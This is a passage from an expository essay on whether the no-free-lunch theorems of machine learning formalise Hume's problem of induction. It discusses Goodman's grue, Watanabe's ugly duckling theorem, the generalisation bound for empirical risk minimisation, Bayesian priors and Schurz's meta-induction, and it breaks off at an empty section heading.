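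### A theorem about past problems

Wolpert took a step towards a theorem that would supply the second horn as well. He imagined two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms for a series of optimisation problems. Someone records whose algorithm does better on each problem, and so far Smith has usually won. One rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, while another predicts that Jones will start to win instead.

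Each problem is a case and each winner a label, so the theorem applies. Over all the ways of completing the record, the second rule does as well as the first, and this is so even if Jones's algorithms do nothing but search at random. Wolpert concludes that without some assumption about which universes are probable, Smith's record gives no reason to expect further success. (He declines to consider what this means for tenure decisions.)

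Ebtekar and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call "Meta-No Free Lunch". It concerns a learner who faces a series of N learning problems, each with n cases and k possible labels, and has seen the complete target functions of the first m. There are k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ ways to fill in the rest of the series. For any given target function, exactly k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of these assign it to the next problem.

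If seven of ten oatmeal problems have been solved, there are 16,777,216 ways to fill in the last three. Each of the 256 target functions is the answer to the eighth problem in 65,536 of those ways. This proof is the same as the earlier count of target functions, except that whole problems take the place of single cases.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude from this that "past experience cannot serve as a root justification for inductive biases", and they extend the point to experience that organisms inherit. In their toy model of evolution, each creature in an infinite population computes one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are tested on a new number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. If all functions are equally common at the start, 1 creature in 19 survives the first day. Of those that survive the first three days, again only 1 in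 19 survives the fourth. Selection has removed the creatures that fail on the old numbers, but the survivors are no better at new ones.

Hume's charge of circularity has two parts, the fourth and fifth rows of the table. The corollary bears on the fourth, since it shows that a record of past problems never settles the next one by logic alone, so anyone who forecasts from the record must add an assumption. It does not show, as Hume held, that the added assumption is the very principle the forecaster is trying to support. Within one problem, an eater might assume that untried kinds of oatmeal resemble tried ones. To argue from past problems to the next, the eater has to assume that later problems resemble earlier ones. A person could accept either assumption without the other.

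If both are instances of one principle of uniformity, the argument is circular, as Hume said. Otherwise it leads to a regress, in which each bias depends on another at a higher level. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) describes the regress informally. Any procedure for checking whether an analyst has chosen the right variables starts from its own finite list of things to check, and so "inherits the original problem one level up". A regress may be as bad as a circle, but it is a different objection and might have a different answer.

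The fifth row, the ban on circular arguments, has no counterpart in the counting. Some philosophers have denied that all circular arguments are harmful. They argue that using a rule is not the same as assuming as a premise that the rule is reliable. The standard reply, which Wesley Salmon gave in 1957, is that counter-induction can support itself in the same way.

Suppose that betting on sameness has succeeded in all seven solved oatmeal problems, and betting against it has failed in all seven. Someone who expects the past to continue will bet on sameness in the eighth, while someone who expects the past to reverse will bet against it because that bet has always failed. Each rule, applied to the same record, supports its own continued use, which is a good reason to give this kind of support no weight. The corollary implies that both futures are possible, but it doesn't settle whether a rule's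 support for itself counts as an argument for using it.

The corollary mostly repeats the first horn one level up, as expected from a proof that reuses the original count with larger units. However, on a reading that the encyclopedia associates with the philosopher Samir Okasha, Hume's second horn covers every argument with an empirical premise, including deductive ones. On that reading, the corollary also covers part of the second horn, because it rules out deductive arguments from a record of past problems to the next problem. But defenders of induction rarely make such arguments. They say that the record makes success likely, and answering them requires Hume's circularity charge.

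### Green and grue

Lauc thinks the theorems formalise the "new riddle of induction", which Nelson Goodman published in the mid-twentieth century, and that comparing them with Hume's argument was a mistake.

Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who follows the advice to project past patterns into the future can therefore conclude either that all emeralds are green or that all emeralds are grue. If nobody examines an emerald before the chosen date, the first conclusion implies that it is green and the second that it is blue.

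"Grue" seems artificial because its definition includes a date, but Goodman argued that which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the riddle to be about describing induction rather than justifying it. Even if we knew that induction was justified, we would not know which inferences to make.

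Lauc argues that the standard proof of the theorem constructs grue-like concepts. For any concept a learner might face, the proof pairs it with a twin that agrees with it on the training data and reverses it everywhere else. After six bad bowls, the twin of "no kind is tasty" is "a bowl is tasty if it is hot and bright". The learner sees the same data in both cases and so makes the same predictions. If it is right about a proportion p of the unseen cases under the first concept, it is right about 1 − p of them under the twin. (Lauc writes −p, which is correct only for gains and losses relative to chance.) Its average accuracy over the pair is therefore one half. All the possible concepts pair off in this way, so its average over all of them is also one half.

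He then restates the riddle as a theorem that any inductive strategy's success, averaged over all possible languages, is no better than guessing. He adds that the set of concepts may be restricted if it is "closed under permutation", which means that exchanging labels between cases always yields a concept in the set. This condition comes from the theorems about search, and it is not enough for prediction. The set that contains only "every kind is tasty" and "no kind is tasty" satisfies it, yet the eater can learn which is true by tasting a single bowl. The pairing argument works only if the set contains the twin of each member.

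Lauc is right about the construction, but Hume uses it too. His salty snow agrees with experience up to a point and then departs from it. Treated as a way the world might be, the twin shows that a prediction can fail, which is Hume's first horn. It becomes Goodman's riddle when treated as a rival generalisation with the same evidence behind it, because it then shows that "expect more of the same" does not select a prediction.

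The theorems also don't reproduce everything in Goodman. He thought that people are entitled to project "green" but not "grue", and he looked for the difference in how well each word is entrenched in past practice. The theorems average over all concepts, which treats the two alike.

The riddle also raises a problem for Hume's principle that nature is uniform. If future emeralds turn out to be blue, nature will have changed with respect to green but stayed uniform with respect to grue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald remark that the principle is therefore arguably empty, since it excludes nothing until someone specifies which properties matter.

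The same is true of an assumption that Tom Mitchell introduced to overcome the theorems, and that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* links to Hume's principle. Roughly, it holds that a hypothesis that fits enough training examples will also fit unseen ones. Taken literally, it supports both "no kind is tasty" and "a bowl is tasty if it is hot and bright", which contradict each other. More data would not help, because as long as one kind remains untried, two hypotheses fit the data perfectly and give different answers for that kind. The assumption works only if somebody has already introduced the bias by narrowing down the set of hypotheses.

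### Two classes of 361 functions

Learning theory seems to offer a way of telling the sensible hypothesis from its twin, and Ebtekar and colleagues test it on their earlier example, the unknown function on the numbers from 0 to 18. The observations were f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the two candidates, in the same wrap-around arithmetic (modulo 19), are

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

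The second candidate, f₂, is the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) from the earlier discussion, multiplied out. The product of the three brackets is zero only at 4, 8 and 11, so f₁ and f₂ disagree about the other sixteen numbers. At x = 0, for example, f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9.

Learning theorists advise choosing hypotheses from a small class, because a large one can fit almost anything. Polynomials with powers up to x³ form a class of 19⁴, or 130,321, functions. Nineteen of them fit the three observations, and these nineteen take each possible value exactly once at x = 0, so the class gives no guidance about the next case. Straight lines, of the form a₁x + a₀, form a class of 19², or 361. Two observations determine a line, and if the labels were random, the third would fall on it only one time in 19, so it looks like evidence when all three fall on the line f₁.

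But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Here too, two observations fix the function and the third tests it, and f₂ passes. If the true function is f₁, the first class does well and the second does badly on most samples, and the reverse holds if it is f₂.

Ebtekar and colleagues admit that the second class feels like cheating, because they built it from f₂ after seeing the data. The complaint is reasonable, since a class fitted to the observations cannot fail to match them, but it concerns how they found the class. Someone who had happened to name the same class before seeing the data would have passed the same test fairly. The complaint does not explain why people would name the straight lines in advance and not the other class.

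Goodman's answer about "green" also applies to the claim that the straight lines are more natural. An observer could always record z = y − x³ + 4x² and never write down the label y.

| x | Usual record, y | Other record, z |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 18 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 0 (prediction from a straight line) | 0 | 9 |

In the second observer's records, f₂ is the straight line −6x + 9, and f₁ is a cubic. Both observers fit a straight line to three points, and each can translate the other's records without losing anything. At x = 0, y and z are equal, so the observers make conflicting predictions about the same number.

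A general preference for low powers of x would favour the first observer only after someone had decided to measure y. It can also fail on functions that are easy to describe. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner who insists on polynomials of low degree will do very badly on the function that maps every number from 0 to 9 to 0 and every number from 10 to 18 to 10. They prefer to measure simplicity by the length of computer programs, though that raises questions too.

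### The ugly duckling

Hume's principle is that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so its meaning depends on what counts as resemblance. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a result about resemblance, the "theorem of the ugly duckling", which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose that two things are alike to the extent that they share properties, and that every possible property counts equally. If any selection from the eight kinds of oatmeal counts as a property, there are 256 properties. Any two different kinds share 64 of them, because a property that belongs to both may or may not belong to each of the other six, which gives 2⁶ possibilities. A hot, bright, reeking bowl therefore has as much in common with a cold, dull, odourless one as with a hot, bright, odourless one. By the same reasoning, an ugly duckling resembles a swan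 as much as two swans resemble each other.

The connection with the later theorems is direct, because each property in this sense corresponds to a target function. Choosing a target means choosing which of the eight kinds are tasty. Of the 128 targets on which a given tried kind is tasty, an untried kind is tasty on exactly 64, the same as Watanabe's number. Anyone who judges one bowl to be more like a second than a third is giving some properties more weight than others, and the same weighting lets a learner predict one bowl from another.

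### Rules and habits

Hume discussed people who expect more of the same, and he left it to common sense to determine what counts as the same. The theorems cover every rule that turns data into predictions, so they still apply when a defender of induction replaces a crude rule with a subtle one.

The counts are also new. Hume argued that experience cannot demonstrate what the next case will be, but he had no way to state how much it leaves open. A seventh bowl of oatmeal cuts the four remaining targets to two, but these still divide evenly over the last bowl. The arithmetic makes it easier to see that more data rules out possibilities but leaves the rest evenly divided over the next case.

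In other respects, Hume's argument covers more than the theorems do. It applies even to judgements that no fixed rule captures, and it includes an account of why people reason inductively, which the theorems lack. Hume compared expecting heat when we see a flame to feeling love when we receive a benefit, and thought both equally unavoidable. He suggested that this instinct might be less "liable to error and mistake" than slow and fallible reasoning. He also listed rules for judging causes and effects in the *Treatise*, so he evidently thought some inductions better than others. In Wolpert's framework, custom is one learning algorithm among many. The mathematics does not explain why people have that one, or show whether a creature that cannot help using it is doing anything wrong.

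The theorems are also limited to what can be proved. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that when Schaffer and Wolpert denied that induction has a rigorous or formal justification, they may have meant only to describe the limits of what mathematics can establish. An eater who regards six bad bowls as a good but inconclusive reason to avoid the seventh does not contradict any of the counts. To show that this eater is unjustified, a sceptic would need Hume's circularity charge and the claim in the last row of the table, that justification depends on a supporting chain of reasoning.

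## Justifying induction relative to local assumptions

Hume and the computer scientists who argued over the theorems all linked the success of induction to the character of the world as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this link. They think it highly implausible that people who use learning algorithms rely on a general belief about how learnable the world is. Someone who predicts how oatmeal will taste, for example, relies on beliefs about oatmeal. If they are right, a defender of induction would have to justify many small assumptions instead of one very large one, which may or may not be easier.

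### One assumption or many

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simple example to show that Hume's principle, that the future resembles the past, doesn't tell us which patterns will continue. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason, on that account, to expect to be under 40 on the next one. The future resembles the past only in some respects, so anyone who extends a pattern needs a belief about that particular pattern. A belief about what bread is made of might support a prediction about the next loaf, but not one about a person's age.

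In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume had missed this because of a logical error called a quantifier shift. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the argument, every induction needs some empirical assumption, but it does not follow that there is one assumption that every induction needs. Similarly, every child has a mother, but no one woman need be the mother of all children. If N(i, a) stands for "induction i needs assumption a", the true claim is ∀i ∃a N(i, a), whereas Hume's claim is ∃a ∀i N(i, a).

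A follower of Hume might try to recover the single assumption by joining all the particular ones into a long conjunction. If true, the conjunction would justify every induction, but none would need all of it. Someone who expects a loaf to be nourishing can be wrong about metals without weakening the inference.

Hume's charge of circularity depends on the stronger claim, that every argument from experience assumes that nature is uniform. If that is true, an argument from experience for the uniformity of nature is circular. But if the belief about bread rests on experiments in chemistry, and the chemists relied on beliefs about their scales and flasks, then nobody has assumed what they set out to prove.

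Separate assumptions are not enough to avoid the circle. According to the encyclopedia, inductions must also have no rule in common, because defending a shared rule by its past success would still be circular. The philosopher Samir Okasha, who developed Sober's argument, took this further step in 2001. He argued that Hume's mistake was to believe that universally applicable rules govern induction, and that the sceptical argument fails without that belief.

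Okasha nevertheless recommended that people update their beliefs by *conditionalisation*, the Bayesian procedure that turns a prior into a posterior. He argued that this is not a rule of induction, although it looks very much like a universal one. A rule of induction tells people "what beliefs [they] should have, given [their] data", whereas the result of conditionalisation also depends on what they believed before. For example, the two eaters with different priors both conditionalised on the same six bad bowls of oatmeal and reached different conclusions about the next bowl.

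According to the encyclopedia, this answer is unsatisfactory because all the inferences in Okasha's picture still share the rule of conditionalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more modest lesson from the exchange. They give up only rules whose only input is data, which were already unattractive because of the results against a universal learner. They keep general rules that also take local assumptions as input.

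### Facts in place of rules

The philosopher of science John D. Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no schema of inductive inference is universal and that facts about a particular domain support each induction made within it. In one example, chemists who have melted a few samples of bismuth at about 271 degrees Celsius conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature. The inference works because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point. An inference of the same form gives poor results for wax, a name that covers many different mixtures, so the form cannot be what justifies the conclusion about bismuth.

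A review of the paper, *John Norton* (2011), presents the theory as a game of justification against a sceptic. A chemist makes a claim about all bismuth, the sceptic asks what justifies it, and the chemist cites facts about elements instead of a rule of inference.

Norton also thinks that this makes the risk of an induction easier to assess, since people can investigate the facts behind it. For example, the word "generally" in the statement about elements allows for exceptions such as phosphorus, which comes in several forms. White phosphorus melts at 44 degrees, and red phosphorus only at several hundred. A careful chemist would therefore want to know whether bismuth comes in several forms too. Each new fact of this kind allows further inductions or rules some out.

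In a separate paper on Hume, Norton concludes that the problem of induction "can no longer be set up". The problem is usually posed as a demand to justify a rule such as "if all past A's have been B, the next A will be B", and if there are no such rules, the demand has nothing to apply to.

Critics have looked for good inductions that no local fact supports. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses a challenge by the philosopher Richard Dawid, based on one of Norton's thought experiments. A ball rests on top of a specially shaped dome, and Newton's laws allow it to start rolling at any moment but give no probability for when. Dawid adapted the example so that certain inductions seem reasonable even though no local facts appear to support them. Marc Lange makes a similar point with historical cases in which scientists generalised with hardly any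 background theory. Such cases matter even if they are rare, because a sceptic will naturally choose the ones where the reasoner knows least.

Norton's theory also fits badly with machine learning, which consists of general procedures. People use the same few algorithms on medical scans and bank loans, so an account of induction that excludes such general procedures leaves out a large part of current practice.

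### Algorithms with two inputs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account includes both the procedures and the local facts. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone. They point out that many standard algorithms also take a *model* as input, which the user must supply for each new problem.

Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The user specifies a model, which is a set F of hypotheses, such as all decision trees of a certain size. ERM selects the hypothesis in F that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, with an arbitrary rule to settle ties. In the next table, the training data are the six bad bowls of oatmeal, and only the hot, bright kinds are untried. The table shows what ERM does under three different models.

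| Model | Hypothesis with the fewest mistakes | Prediction for the untried kinds |
|---|---|---|
| "All kinds are tasty" and "no kind is tasty" | "No kind is tasty" | Both bad |
| "Tasty only if hot and bright" and "tasty unless hot and bright" | "Tasty only if hot and bright" | Both tasty |
| All 256 target functions | Four-way tie | None, until the user breaks the tie |

The data and the procedure are the same in every row, so the difference comes from the model alone. Whether ERM favours more of the same depends on the model, because ERM makes no predictions without one. Once the user supplies a model, the two together form an ordinary algorithm that takes only data as input. That algorithm has an inductive bias, and all the theorems apply to it.

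The choice of F rests on the fairly weak assumption that some hypothesis in F has an IID risk far enough below one half to be useful. The hypothesis need not be true. For example, an eater who considers only smell may be ignoring half the causes of bad oatmeal and still predict well enough which oatmeal is bad.

To justify ERM, we can ask whether it makes good use of whatever F it is given, which is a question we can answer mathematically. It makes little sense to ask what the world must be like for ERM to succeed, since that depends on F.

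### The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation

Suppose that F is finite and that the n observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution, whatever that distribution is. Then the expected risk of the hypothesis that ERM selects exceeds the risk of the best hypothesis in F by at most

√(ln|F| / (2n)),

where |F| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 observations, this is about 0.059. If the best hypothesis is wrong 10 per cent of the time, ERM's choice will on average be wrong less than 16 per cent of the time.

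| Number of hypotheses | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 1 million | 0.263 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 1 trillion | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.037 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | no use | 0.589 | 0.186 |

The bound grows very slowly with the number of hypotheses because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. A model with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, still gives a meaningful guarantee after 10,000 observations. For many infinite models, learning theorists replace ln|F| with a measure of how varied the hypotheses' predictions can be.

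The proof is short. Write R(f) for the risk of a hypothesis f, and r(f) for its training error, the share of the n observations that it gets wrong. For a hypothesis that somebody picks before seeing the data, r(f) is an average of n independent results, so it is unlikely to fall far below R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, makes this exact. For every positive number η,

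E[exp(ηn(R(f) − r(f)))] ≤ exp(η²n/8),

where E is the expected value over all the samples that might have come up.

ERM, however, picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. Call its choice f̂. Since ERM looks for a low training error, it tends to pick a hypothesis that has been lucky. To allow for this, one adds up the exponentials for every member of F. They are all positive and the one for f̂ is among them, so their sum is at least as large as the one for f̂, which gives

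E[exp(ηn(R(f̂) − r(f̂)))] ≤ |F| exp(η²n/8).

The exponential of an average is never greater than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn therefore leads to

E[R(f̂) − r(f̂)] ≤ ln|F|/(ηn) + η/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln|F|/n) minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals √(ln|F|/(2n)). Luck can contribute at most this much on average. By definition, f̂ makes no more training errors than the best hypothesis in F, whose expected training error equals its risk. The expected risk of f̂ is therefore at most the risk of the best hypothesis plus √(ln|F|/(2n)), which proves the bound.

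The same proof also applies, in reverse, to *anti-ERM*, which selects the hypothesis with the most training errors. Its expected risk falls short of the worst risk in F by at most the same amount. If the risks in a model of 1,000 hypotheses range from 0.1 to 0.9, then after 1,000 observations ERM has an expected risk of at most 0.159, and anti-ERM has an expected risk of at least 0.841. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to claim that ERM has no better justification than anti-ERM. They know of no condition under which anti-ERM provably does better with the same model, and doubt that there is an interesting one.

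The account works less well for neural networks. If a network has a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, the corresponding model has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses. The bound then does not fall below one half until there are about 44 million observations, yet such networks often predict well after far fewer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, favours some of the many solutions that fit the data. Part of the bias therefore lies in the method rather than the model, and the two are hard to separate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald claim only that many algorithms depend on a model in their sense, but the exceptions include some of the most successful ones.

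### Why the bound does not contradict Wolpert

Once ERM and anti-ERM have the same model, Wolpert's theorem applies to both, so each has an off-training-set error of one half on average over all targets. This seems incompatible with the bound, which places ERM close to the best hypothesis in F and anti-ERM close to the worst for every distribution, and therefore also on average over all targets.

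In an appendix, Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the best and worst hypotheses in F are almost equally bad under Wolpert's uniform distribution. This is a better explanation than the one Wolpert suggested, which is that his theorem concerns off-training-set error while the bound concerns IID risk. That difference cannot be the whole answer, because the two measures of error almost coincide in large problems.

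Their argument can be illustrated with forty yes-or-no features, all combinations of which are equally likely, a model of 1,000 hypotheses, and a million observations. By Wolpert's theorem, ERM's average risk is then within a millionth of one half. By the bound, this is at most 0.0019 above the average risk of the best hypothesis, which must therefore be at least 0.498. Similarly, the average risk of the worst hypothesis is at most 0.502. ERM finds nearly the best hypothesis in the model, but even the best is hardly better than random guessing on average.

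Drawing a target at random amounts to tossing a coin for each of 1.1 trillion cases, so any fixed hypothesis will almost certainly be wrong about very nearly half of them, and 1,000 attempts do not help. With only eight kinds of oatmeal, however, the tosses often come out uneven, so the better of "all kinds are tasty" and "no kind is tasty" is wrong about 36 per cent of the kinds on average.

Even without a uniform distribution, anti-ERM does better than ERM in some situations, but its advantage is always small. After 1,000 observations, with a model F of 1,000 hypotheses, ERM's expected risk is at most 0.059 above that of the best hypothesis, and anti-ERM's is at most 0.059 below that of the worst. Anti-ERM's expected risk can therefore be at most 0.118 lower than ERM's, and only if all the hypotheses in F have nearly the same risk. If F contains a perfect hypothesis and its exact opposite,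 ERM's expected risk is at least 0.882 lower than anti-ERM's.

Wolpert said his theorems allow this kind of head-to-head difference, which holds whatever probabilities one gives to the possible situations. Even someone with no idea how to weight them can see that ERM can do much better than anti-ERM but at most slightly worse. However, the comparison assumes that both use the same model and that the observations are independent draws from a single source.

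The two results also differ in that the bound describes how ERM performs over all the samples it might receive, whereas one of Wolpert's theorems holds the sample fixed. Suppose that one of the eater's 1,000 hypotheses is right about all 1,000 bowls in a sample, each of a different kind. Someone who is certain of the uniform prior has to regard this as a coincidence and still expect the hypothesis to be wrong about half of the untried kinds. The bound remains true because such coincidences almost never happen under that prior. When every hypothesis has a risk of about one half, the chance that any of the 1,000 is wrong about fewer than 40 per cent of the bowls is at most about two in a million.

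A method can thus be right for nearly all samples without its conclusion being believable for each one. The encyclopedia takes this distinction from the philosopher Ian Hacking and uses it to criticize Donald Williams's 1947 attempt to justify induction by the fact that most large samples resemble the populations they come from. That fact does imply that someone who infers what a population is like from a large sample will usually be right, but one needs a prior to say how probable the conclusion is after a particular sample.

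### Premises for a Bayesian

Many Bayesians accept this and regard the prior as a premise. Sterkenburg describes a "Bayesian establishment view", which he associates with Colin Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000) and with work by Simon Huttegger (2017). According to this view, rationality requires people to have coherent degrees of belief, meaning ones that obey the rules of probability, and to update them by conditionalisation. It does not restrict the prior, which expresses a person's inductive assumptions. Nobody can justify these assumptions absolutely, and any prior is suitable in some circumstances and unsuitable in others.

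Howson compared this with deductive logic. A valid argument does not establish its premises, and nobody considers that a flaw in logic. Similarly, he wrote, "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out", where a synthetic judgment is a claim about the world that might be false. Each eater's posterior follows from a prior and the six bad bowls as strictly as a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises.

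If the prior states what a person really believes, then conditionalising and choosing the most likely answer is the best strategy according to those beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that most practitioners treat only the set of distributions with positive prior probability as an assumption, and choose the weights within it partly for convenience. If the set contains the true distribution, then under weak conditions and with suitable weights, their predictions will still approach those of someone who knew that distribution.

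This condition is stronger than the assumption behind ERM, which requires only a useful hypothesis. If the set contains a distribution that predicts well but none that is true, a Bayesian may never settle on the one that predicts well, however much data they see. Grünwald has studied such failures in detail.

*Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) challenges Howson's comparison with logic. Howson wanted to justify inductive reasoning without having to justify its conclusions, and the paper argues that this separation is impossible. It first builds the best case for Howson, drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. On this view, people begin every inquiry with many beliefs already, and they need to justify only the changes they make to them. Conditionalisation then looks like the right rule for making those changes, because it keeps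 their old beliefs as far as the evidence permits.

The difficulty is that a rule of this kind makes new beliefs depend on the prior, even if the prior is unjustified. Suppose an eater favours "no kind is tasty" because of a dream. After six bad bowls, conditionalisation requires this person to be even surer that the next kind will be bad. If the prior was only a prejudice, there is no reason to stay as close to it as possible, so de Canson concludes that nobody can justify the rule while leaving the prior unjustified. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's well-known defence of conditionalisation has the same limitation. They prove that conditionalisation maximises expected accuracy, but this expectation is calculated using the prior.

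A Bayesian can adopt a weaker rule, which only forbids combining a certain prior with the wrong posterior. The dreamer can obey it by giving up the prior. De Canson replies that this rule does not determine which posterior to adopt, so it cannot be the logic of induction that Howson promised. But deductive logic has the same limit, since someone who sees that a valid argument leads from a foolish premise to a foolish conclusion ought to drop the premise rather than accept the conclusion. Howson's comparison with deductive logic therefore supports the weaker rule, though adopting it makes his solution less of a solution. Sterkenburg also notes that Howson, unlike Huttegger, did not count conditionalisation among the core principles of Bayesianism, so the criticism may apply better to other Bayesians than to him.

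This does little to weaken Sterkenburg and Grünwald's claim about algorithms, which is that someone who has reason to believe in a model also has reason to expect the algorithm to do well with it. They don't claim this for a user who has no reason to believe in the model.

### The regress

As Sober emphasised, an assumption that supports an induction needs support of its own. The chemist in the game with the sceptic infers that all bismuth melts at 271 degrees because samples of an element share a melting point. The chemist can support that assumption by citing iron, tin and lead, but chemists have melted only some of the world's supply of these metals. Generalising from those samples is another induction and needs another assumption, perhaps about how atoms bind together. The evidence for that assumption also consists of samples, so the justification leads to a regress instead of Hume's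 circle.

Okasha thinks this is progress. "Perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all", he writes, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes. On Hume's picture, everyone who reasons inductively depends on a vast assumption about the world that nobody can test, whereas on the local picture people can test any given assumption while relying on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, though they agree that it is much closer to how researchers actually justify their conclusions. A chemist who doubts a melting point, for example, checks the purity of the sample without questioning whether nature is uniform. But the sceptic's objection is that each such test is itself an induction, so adding more tests does not answer it.

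Norton maintains that the regress ends harmlessly. Thomas Kelly objected in 2010 that the material theory does not guarantee this, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald share his doubt. It is hard to see where the regress could stop. If it stops at a general fact, one can ask what supports that fact, and if it stops at observations, no general fact supports the first inference beyond them. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn conclude that the regress is as good a basis for scepticism as the circle was.

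Machine learning offers a clearer view of what remains to be justified, because its assumptions are explicit. The choice of model is less of a burden than it first appears. The proof of the bound limits how far the risk of ERM's choice can exceed its training error on average, and it does so for any model, good or bad. An eater who supplies a useless set of 1,000 hypotheses will therefore almost certainly find out, because even the best of them will be wrong about nearly half of 1,000 bowls. (This holds only if the eater chooses the set before seeing the data, unlike the class of 361 functions built around a particular cubic.)

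The eater cannot check in this way the assumption that the bowls already tried and the bowls still to come are independent draws from one source. If the mill changes its oats after the thousandth morning, the bound no longer applies to the bowls that follow. A reviewer suggested to Sterkenburg and Grünwald that ERM, whatever its model, relies on the assumption that the evidence so far is not misleading. They agree and call this a "meta-bias", but attribute it to the way learning theorists set up the problem. Given independent draws from one source, trusting the evidence is provably the better policy.

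So the rule no longer needs support from its own past success, which removes one kind of circularity. The assumption of a single source, however, comes very close to Hume's principle. Sober could reply that the assumption is still local, since the eater makes it about one mill and a doctor makes it about one group of patients, and one may be true while the other is false. But the two assumptions have the same form, and a sceptic can question all such assumptions at once by asking why anyone should expect a source to continue as before.

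Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have an answer. They concede that a full justification of an algorithm's conclusions would also have to justify the model and everything else in the description of the learning problem. They expect the search for that justification to lead out of machine learning almost at once. The eater's belief that the oats always come from the same mill is based on a label, or on years of buying the same brand, not on an algorithm. The reasons for trusting either are the ordinary inductive reasons that Hume questioned.

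## Meta-induction as an answer to the theorems

Schurz accepts that nobody can prove induction reliable. In some possible worlds no method predicts better than a coin toss, and we cannot rule out those worlds by logic alone. He proposes to prove the weaker claim that one method is *optimal*. This means that in the long run it predicts at least as well as any other method available to the person using it. An optimal method can still do badly if all the others do badly too.

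### Reichenbach's vindication

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way in the 1930s and 1940s. He compared using induction to operating on a gravely ill man. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will save the man, but knows that nothing else could, and this is reason enough to operate. Philosophers call this kind of defence a *vindication* because it supports using a method without supporting the belief that it will succeed.

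For Reichenbach, the aim of induction was to find a limiting frequency, such as the share of tasty mornings in an endless series. His method, the *straight rule*, estimates the limit as the share observed so far, which is m/n after m tasty mornings out of n. If the share has a limit, then by definition m/n eventually comes within any chosen distance of it and stays there. If there is no limit, no method can find one. The straight rule therefore succeeds if success is possible at all, and the argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform.

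Many bad rules pass the same test. An eater who estimates the limit as (m + 1,000)/(n + 1,000) also reaches the right answer eventually, but after 100 bad mornings in a row still expects more than 90 per cent of mornings to be tasty.

The aim is also too modest for someone who wants to predict the next bowl. If good and bad mornings alternate, the straight rule correctly finds a limit of one half, but this does not help predict the next bowl. A clairvoyant who foresaw each bowl would do far better. As Schurz notes in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Reichenbach recognised this possibility and answered that an inductivist could discover a successful clairvoyant by applying induction to the success of prediction methods. Reichenbach did not develop this answer, and Schurz's proposal starts from it.

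### The prediction game

Schurz distinguishes *object-induction*, which projects patterns in events, from *meta-induction*, which projects the success of methods. He studies both in a *prediction game*. In each round, a pool of methods predicts the next outcome. The *meta-inductivist* then uses these predictions and each method's past record to make its own prediction. Outcomes and predictions are numbers between 0 and 1.

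The pool can contain learning algorithms, human experts and people who claim to be clairvoyant. Each method need only be *accessible*, meaning that the meta-inductivist can find out or calculate its current prediction in time and keep track of its success. A neighbour who foresees every bowl but tells nobody is not accessible. Schurz excludes such methods because nobody else could have used them.

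The meta-inductivist's regret with respect to a method is the meta-inductivist's total loss minus that method's total loss on the same outcomes. Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds. The meta-inductivist aims to keep average regret low with respect to the best method in the pool, whatever the outcomes.

### Why imitating the best method can fail

The obvious strategy is to copy whichever method has the best record so far. Suppose the pool consists of "always tasty" and "always bad", and the meta-inductivist copies "always tasty" when the two are tied. The strategy is then the same as majority induction, which is wrong every time if bad and good mornings alternate, starting with a bad one. After 1,000 such mornings, each method in the pool has been right 500 times, while the meta-inductivist has not been right once.

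Wolpert describes a version of the strategy, related to work by the physicist Juan Parrondo, and argues that it is better than either of two fixed methods no matter what happens. Schurz replies that the strategy is not universally optimal, and the alternating mornings are a counterexample. The strategy works when one method takes the lead and keeps it.

More sophisticated copying does not help, so the meta-inductivist has to hedge. If the meta-inductivist must commit to "tasty" or "bad" each morning by a fixed rule, Putnam's opponent can make every prediction wrong, while one of the two constant methods is right at least half the time.

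### Weighting by past success

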